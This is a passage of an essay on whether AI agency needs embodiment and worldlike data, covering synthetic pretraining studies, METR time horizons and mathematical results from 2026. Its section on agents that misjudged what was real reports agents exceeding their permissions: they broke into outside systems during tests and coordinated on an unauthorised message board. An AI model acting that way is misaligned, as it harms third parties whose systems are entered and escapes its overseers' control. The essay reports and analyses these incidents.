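Self-driving cars suggest that having a body does not make the decisive difference to how quickly a system learns. They have much of what Rao asked for, including a body to keep from harm, but they need far more practice than people do. The Transformer article reports that the system in Waymo's cars has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. A learner who practices for 50 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour covers 1,500 miles. Waymo's system has therefore driven over 130,000 times as far on real roads, and the cars still make some inexplicable mistakes.

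As LeCun points out, the learner driver also had many years of seeing and moving before the first lesson. But people start with help from evolution too. Within minutes of birth, babies prefer to look at shapes arranged like a face. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, suggests that people may not be better at learning in general, only at learning what matters in the human world. Comparing a teenager with a language model therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the data and how much from the learner.

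There are some early successes with richer data. A robot using V-JEPA 2, a version of LeCun's design built at Meta, learned to move particular objects on command although it had never seen them before. Google's Genie 3 generates realistic scenes from a text prompt and lets an AI agent move around in them, which could give agents practice without a physical body. But an agent can spend only a few minutes in a scene and can do little more than walk and jump.

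World Labs, which makes a similar system, says such models show what a viewer would see rather than what is there. A city may look perfect from above but become incoherent when somebody tries to drive through it. The taxi network similarly produced legal routes that implied impossible streets. Visual data, like lists of directions, evidently don't guarantee a coherent world model.

Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2. This is a hopeful comparison from someone who builds them, and it doesn't measure how much they gain from scale. A leap like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would require far more data, and the most useful kind, first-person video of ordinary tasks, is scarce. Some companies pay people to wear head-mounted cameras while they cook and do laundry.

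Language-model agents are well ahead on long tasks, while planning with a learned world model still works only for fairly short and specific ones. This is an imperfect comparison of text and sensory data, because language models have had much more data to learn from, leading ones also learn from images, and most of their long tasks take place on computers, where attempts are easy to make and results arrive quickly. Still, their success is strong evidence that a system can become a capable agent in software without ever having a body. For driving or household work, the evidence favours systems that have practised the movements or learned from data about them.

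### Training on worlds that don't exist

The opposite experiment is to train a network on data that describes nothing real. If networks could learn useful things only from the physical world, this training should be useless.

Cellular automata are a convenient source of such data. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is either 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Some rules produce a blank row or a repeating pattern, some produce near-random patterns, and a few produce intricate structures that move and collide.

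Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, trained a separate GPT-2 network on each of a selection of these rules. They then froze the body of each network and trained only its input and output layers on new tasks. The tasks were solving puzzles in which shapes changed colour, rotated or moved, and predicting the next move in games between strong chess players. Networks trained on complex patterns generally did better than those trained on uniform or repeating ones. Some of the most chaotic rules were also poor training, perhaps because they left too little structure to learn.

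Each row depends only on the one before it, so a network could succeed by learning the eight entries of its rule. The networks trained on complex patterns still paid more attention to earlier rows. They may have learned to use earlier information in ways that helped with other tasks. But the puzzles were artificial, and because nearly all the networks eventually solved them, the team compared learning speed rather than final performance.

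Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, tried the idea on language. Their automata ran on a 12-by-12 grid with ten possible symbols in each cell, and each rule was a small, randomly generated neural network. Every sequence had a different rule, so the language model had to work out the rule from the earlier grids. The team trained the model on 164 million tokens of this data, then on ordinary text, code or mathematics.

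They measured the benefit in perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction error. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The warm-up usually lowered perplexity by 4% to 6%, for example from 20 to about 19, in models with up to 3 billion parameters. It even worked better than a warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of real text. The effect on reasoning was uneven. The share of school maths problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%. On BigBench-Lite, a collection of reasoning tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%.

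Lee and colleagues suggest that text is good training data because of its structure, not its subject. When they reset different parts of the network after the warm-up, resetting the attention layers, which draw on earlier tokens, did the most damage. After the warm-up, the network also had 22 times as many components that detect an earlier occurrence of the current pattern as a randomly initialised network. These components help a model continue a pattern of symbols or words.

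### A benefit that may be a weak baseline

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced one of these experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and got a similar gain, 5.4%. Then they made the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training much smaller. This change alone improved the model without a warm-up by 9.0%, and the model with a warm-up no longer did better than the one without.

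They also found a problem with how earlier studies compared automata with real text as a warm-up. Those studies restarted the training procedure between the warm-up and the main stage, even when both used ordinary text. In their own experiments, such a restart made the final result worse. Part of the automata's apparent advantage may therefore have come from a restart that the real-text runs didn't need.

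An extra warm-up on automata or brackets still gave even a well-prepared network a smaller benefit when it trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit had gone by a billion tokens. When the warm-up had to share a fixed compute budget with ordinary training, it never lowered the prediction error on text. Even when only 100 million tokens of text were available, training on them again was a better use of compute than the warm-up. The network also started to forget the automata as soon as it switched to text. Mixing the artificial data in throughout training prevented this, but didn't significantly improve the predictions of text.

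*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) reports more positive results. The researchers trained models with up to 7 billion parameters for 500 steps on sequences of brackets, then on ordinary data. Every opening bracket was eventually closed, but pairs of different types could overlap, as in "([)]". Averaged over ten tests of reading, science and common sense, scores rose by 0.8 points for models with 500 million parameters, 1.4 for 1 billion, 1.3 for 3 billion and about 0.6 for 7 billion. In one comparison, a 3-billion-parameter model with the bracket training scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the same model without it scored only 62.0 after 84 billion.

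Yamaguchi and colleagues found that training on brackets steadily improved a model's judgments of grammar in only one of 12 combinations of model size and training data. Earlier researchers had supposed that brackets teach a model something about grammar, which also has nested parts. The models improved more reliably at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a passage. Both that task and matching brackets require the model to find a particular earlier item. Artificial, orderly data is not always useful. Removing duplicates from a list requires only a record of what has already appeared, and training on this task lowered the average score by 7.2 points.

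The two studies do not directly contradict each other, since one mainly measured prediction error and the other mainly measured test scores. Yamaguchi and colleagues also kept the network's starting numbers fixed, so better starting numbers might have reduced their gain, and they ran most configurations only once. Together, the studies suggest that artificial data can teach a network to look back for relevant information, but that ordinary text teaches this too and soon makes the head start small or irrelevant.

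### Starting with no data at all

Other researchers have pre-trained networks without human data. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) trained networks on the output of random computations and found that they then learned faster from real data and generalised better. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) used a system that generates its own computations. One network, the generator, writes short programs, and a second network, the learner, tries to predict their output. Both start from random parameters.

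Cowsik and colleagues give the generator a high reward when a program's output would change the learner in a way closely related to the learner's recent changes. The reward is low when the learner has already mastered the output or can't build on it. Rewarding difficult output would fail, because random noise is as difficult as possible and contains nothing to learn. Within 512 rounds, the generator had found programs for the Fibonacci sequence and for quadratic and cubic sequences. The team found none of these among 164 million programs drawn at random.

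They then tested the learner on real text, images, speech, music and DNA, without any training on them. Its error fell predictably as the compute for self-play grew:

L(C) = E + A·C^−α.

For web text, α was 0.123, so ten times as much compute reduces the part of the error above the floor E by about 25% (10^−0.123 ≈ 0.75). Published figures for models trained on real text imply reductions of 10% to 20%. Self-play still isn't a better way to learn English, because its floor is higher. Progress was much slower with programs drawn at random from the same programming language, so the choice of programs mattered.

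To explain this, Cowsik and colleagues divide what a model can learn into universal structure and contingent information. Universal structure includes regularities such as copying, recursion and parts within parts, which appear in many kinds of data. Contingent information is particular to one world, such as the name of France's capital. They extend the Chinchilla law to

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ,

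where D_c is the amount of contingent information and D_u the amount of universal structure. Self-play increases only D_u, so the third term stays where it was and keeps the total error high. This fits the results but is an interpretation, and the experiments didn't measure the two kinds of information separately.

The learner can also pick up some features of a document while reading it. After seeing enough examples of strings written backwards, it could reverse a new string almost perfectly with no further training. But these models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the team chose some training settings by checking the error on real text and DNA. When they trained a self-play model further on sound recordings, it converged after 320 million tokens, compared with 496 million for a model that started from scratch. Its advantage of lower error had narrowed considerably by the end of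 training.

### The parts of "worldlike" that matter

The evidence supports a need for data that link commands to their physical effects when the task is physical, but not a general need for a body. Physical tasks require these data because text leaves out much of the information needed to see and handle objects. A robot can supply the data, and recordings of other robots or an accurate simulator can supply part of them.

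Consistency matters, but over shorter stretches of data than Rao's argument suggests. Lee and colleagues used automata from an enormous number of unrelated worlds, but each sequence followed one rule throughout, so a model could practise working out a rule and applying it. A large collection of documents can offer similar practice even if the documents contradict one another, as long as each is reasonably consistent. In that sense, the internet is better training data than Rao's term "junk heap" implies.

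A system trained only on invented worlds would be very alien and might become excellent at recognising patterns, but no amount of scaling would give it facts about our world, such as which drug cures a disease or which street leads to the station. To learn them, it would need access to our world, either through records or by investigating it. Text contains a great many such records, which is probably the main reason language models are so far ahead of systems trained from nothing.

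Feedback has the clearest link to agency. AlphaGo Zero had no body, but it learned from the result of every game it played. A robot body may be the only adequate source of feedback for carrying a tray through a crowded room. When the task is inside a computer, software that runs the agent's commands can provide feedback instead.

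## What scaled language-model agents could do by late 2026

Developers now give language models a lot of that kind of feedback. The resulting agents test Rao's 2022 prediction that systems trained on internet data would stay below the human level of agency. They also test Rao's fifth premise, that agency levels off near the human level however much computation a system has.

### Measuring agents in human hours

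The most widely used measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically need for tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the agent runs, and agents that succeed are usually several times faster than people.

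METR first needs human times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. An agent then tries each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve. If t is the human time for a task, h is the agent's horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, then

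chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

The chance of success is one half when t equals h. If an agent has a horizon of 40 hours, a normal working week, and b is 1, it will succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person 10 hours and 20% of tasks that take 160 hours, or about a month of work.

Success rates vary a lot between tasks of similar length, which the average doesn't show. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it completed about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and completed the rest some of the time.

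The original study put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that the best horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. By the spring, these tasks were also too easy for the best models, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

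The newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate.

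### Why a working week is less than it sounds

A 40-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can replace an employee for a week. The people METR timed came to each task without background, like a new hire or a freelancer, so an experienced employee would often be faster. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and METR found that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program checks it.

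The horizon also depends on the field. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen, partly because models see poorly (METR, 2026). Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

An agent that succeeds half the time is useless for many jobs. In the example with a 40-hour horizon, the formula gives a 99% chance of success only for tasks of up to about 24 minutes. That figure is just an illustration, because METR can't measure reliability that high. To do that, METR would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with hardly any faulty ones.

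Even estimates of the 50% time horizon are imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. In another post, METR (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the statistical model lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

*How to game the METR plot* objects that the original set had only 14 tasks in one important range of lengths and that the task descriptions are public. Most are cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, so a developer could train a model on similar ones. This is a good reason to distrust small differences between models, but it explains the whole trend less well, because METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting points.

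It is also unclear what would count as matching people, since people fail at long tasks too. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* estimates the task length beyond which people succeed more often than the model. On METR's data for Claude Opus 4.5, that length was more than 800,000 years, meaning that the model had roughly caught up with the people METR paid. But the estimate falls to 36 minutes if people with better incentives would do about twice as well on the longest tasks. METR's data are good evidence that agents are improving quickly, but poor evidence of whether they have overtaken skilled people.

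### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics make it easier to compare AI with human experts, because experts have tried to solve them and failed. In 1946 Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

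In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The computer-checked proof shows that a fluid obeying these equations can reach infinite speed even if the outside force acting on it is smooth. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. If they all worked the whole time, that is about a hundred years of continuous work.

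The credit is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute bears on how much of the idea came from OpenAI's agents, but not on whether OpenAI's proof is correct. According to Terence Tao's blog, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof in November for fluids with no outside force, also with a great deal of help from AI.

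Agents need more than exhaustive search to find such results. By July 2026 somebody had used Anthropic's Fable model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample takes very little time to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. The model must have searched in promising places, which requires knowing a lot about algebra.

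These results count against the common argument that language models can only recombine what they have read. Transformer quotes Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, who doubts that a language model can invent anything truly new. He compares it to a net that always has small holes, however densely it is woven. A proof that experts had missed for decades is new in the ordinary sense, but Cao might reply that it uses concepts mathematicians already had.

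The proofs show what agents can do at their best, but not how reliable they are, since a solved problem doesn't show how many others the same system failed to solve. Reliability is easier to judge on a fixed set of questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a 98% score on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems.

### Work that nobody can check automatically

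METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

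Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, ran a similar experiment on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch's Kelly Hong tested six models on tasks that its staff do and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The best result was on a data centre analysis, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

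In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. An agent with that last fault can't fix the others by itself, because it has no reason to revise work it already rates highly. In mathematics, a proof checker can catch the agent's errors.

Freelance work provides a broader test than one small organisation's tasks and standards. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Agents still fail at most of this work, but the best agent's share has grown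 about sixfold, from 2.5% when the benchmark first appeared.

Many of these projects involve pictures, video or three-dimensional models, which language models are poorly suited to. But agents also need help with software. Fortune (2026) reports figures from OpenAI on the agents its researchers use. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents between four and eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and researchers handed very little high-level planning to the agents. Tasks completed with human help can reasonably count as the agent's successes when measuring its usefulness, but not its agency.

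Current agents can still get surprisingly far with a vague goal. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about public projects before bidding opened. To produce the first issues, it read the agendas of 201 city and county governments. The planning is impressive, but the business's success depends on customers, who take much longer to respond than a proof checker. Mollick concluded that the model was "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, with important gaps.

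### Agents that misjudged what was real

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems, which led Rao to write that autonomous planning had clearly occurred. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

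This evidence of agency is hard to dismiss. The agents organised themselves without being told to, divided up a long task and got past obstacles in systems that nobody had built for them to practise on. In 2022, one of Rao's readers had warned about coordination between copies of a program, which has now happened.

The models were much less impressive at understanding the situation they were in. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models that the environment was a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

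The false instructions partly explain the mistake, since an employee who has been told that an alarm is a drill may also be slow to notice a fire. Still, these agents knew how computers respond to commands but were wrong about whose computers these were. The theorems on competent agents allow this combination. The mistake didn't prevent the agents from reaching their goal, so reaching it could not have corrected the mistake.

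Such behaviour doesn't always increase with ability. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without OpenAI's product safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test itself and knew what it was looking for, so Astra could still overstep in other situations. In October, agents in another company's evaluation tried to break into Epoch AI's website, though they accessed no private data.

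### How much of this comes from scale

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) attributes most AI progress to scale. He argues that over periods of several years, AI keeps getting more intelligent as developers train it on larger computers. New algorithms have helped, but he sees them largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling", because meaningful improvements in method tend to come from people with access to a lot of compute.

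That correlation has more than one explanation. Some methods may work only at a large scale, but a company with more computers can also test more ideas and hire more people to think of them. Pachocki's own example shows how closely new methods and scaling are linked. In mid-2023, an OpenAI project produced the first results that convinced the company it could scale the training of reasoning models. This training was a new method, and it gave OpenAI something else to scale.

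Benchmark scores are similarly mixed. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew 90% faster from April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. In a separate analysis of four measures, it found faster progress for reasoning models on three and no acceleration on the fourth. It couldn't identify a single cause, because developers started using written reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer within the same few months.

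The pace has since increased again, at least at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data, including results from unreleased models, to estimate that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

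Taken at face value, these central figures mean that progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before. AI's help with research accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. The other 1.2 of the total comes from everything else, including the continued growth of compute. So METR's finding shows that scale doesn't explain most of the acceleration, not that scale has stopped mattering.

The evidence has large gaps. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. AI was helping human researchers more than replacing them. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly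 significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

Pachocki calls automated research a more dramatic form of scaling, since it turns compute into better AI. This is reasonable as economics, but if an AI uses more compute to invent a better training method, the next model improves because the method has changed, which isn't scaling in the strict sense.

The software around a model can matter as much as its training. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in a series of unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9% with special software and 62.7% with the standard software. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the special software let the model keep its reasoning from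 one move to the next, while the standard software discarded it after every move.

A person who forgot every thought after each move would also do badly, so the higher score is probably a better guide to what Astra can do as an agent. But that score measures the model together with a memory that engineers added.

Some leading researchers expect scaling to need more help of this kind. Transformer quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that the "age of scaling" ran from 2020 to 2025 and that AI has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

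The agents of 2026 also use reinforcement learning, tools and memory, so they don't show what a bigger GPT-3 alone could have done. They are still a test of the broader claim that internet data are the wrong foundation, because most of what these models know comes from text and pictures that people produced.

### Whether agency has levelled off

Rao was arguing against the idea of machines as far beyond people as people are beyond viruses, and no such machine exists. But the fifth premise is the narrower claim that agency levels off near the human level. If it did, the best agents should approach that level in one field after another and then stop improving. Instead, they have gone far past it in some fields but remain well below it in others. The difference seems to depend on how easily a program can check the result and how quickly an agent can try again.

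Agents have reached goals in mathematics that experts had failed to reach for decades. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed fewer moves than people on 96% of the levels. So in some fields with clear rules, agents are superhuman in the sense that they reach goals more reliably or more efficiently than skilled people.

Agents have a mixed record on longer tasks. The Navier–Stokes result shows that a large team of them can complete, within days, a piece of mathematics that people had failed to complete. Outside mathematics and similar fields, an agent that succeeds at half of its week-long tasks falls short of professionals, who manage projects for months or years.

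Breadth is harder to judge. Claude Fable 5.2 can attempt more kinds of intellectual work than any one person could, but Epoch's results suggest that it still does much of that work less well than a specialist, and physical work is further behind. The leading models learned first from human data and then, increasingly, from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Pachocki acknowledges that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others.

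Rao could reply that the premise concerned agency relative to the difficulty of the real world, and that mathematics with a proof checker is much more forgiving. Some evidence supports this reply. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Naam argues that the gap is widening.

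However, one measure of an agent's ability can level off while another grows rapidly. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. To complete five-hour tasks half the time, it has to get through 87% of hours without such a mistake. To complete 40-hour tasks half the time, it needs 98.3%. On a chart of hourly success, this improvement would look like a curve flattening out near 100%, even though the agent can now do tasks eight times as long.

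The available evidence does not show returns to computation collapsing either. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year, while the METR horizon has recently grown about tenfold. These figures are only roughly comparable, since the first covers one company and the second covers the best public models, and better methods explain part of the horizon's growth. METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a major bottleneck that would stop progress within the next year, but it had little confidence in that conclusion.

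Forecasters disagree about whether AI will advance in other intellectual work as it has in mathematics. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

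The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that before 2029 AI would rapidly improve itself until it was better than any human expert, and a median estimate of 2040 for the full automation of work. Neither forecast has agency stopping at the human level, and they differ mainly over how soon AI will master work that has no proof checker.
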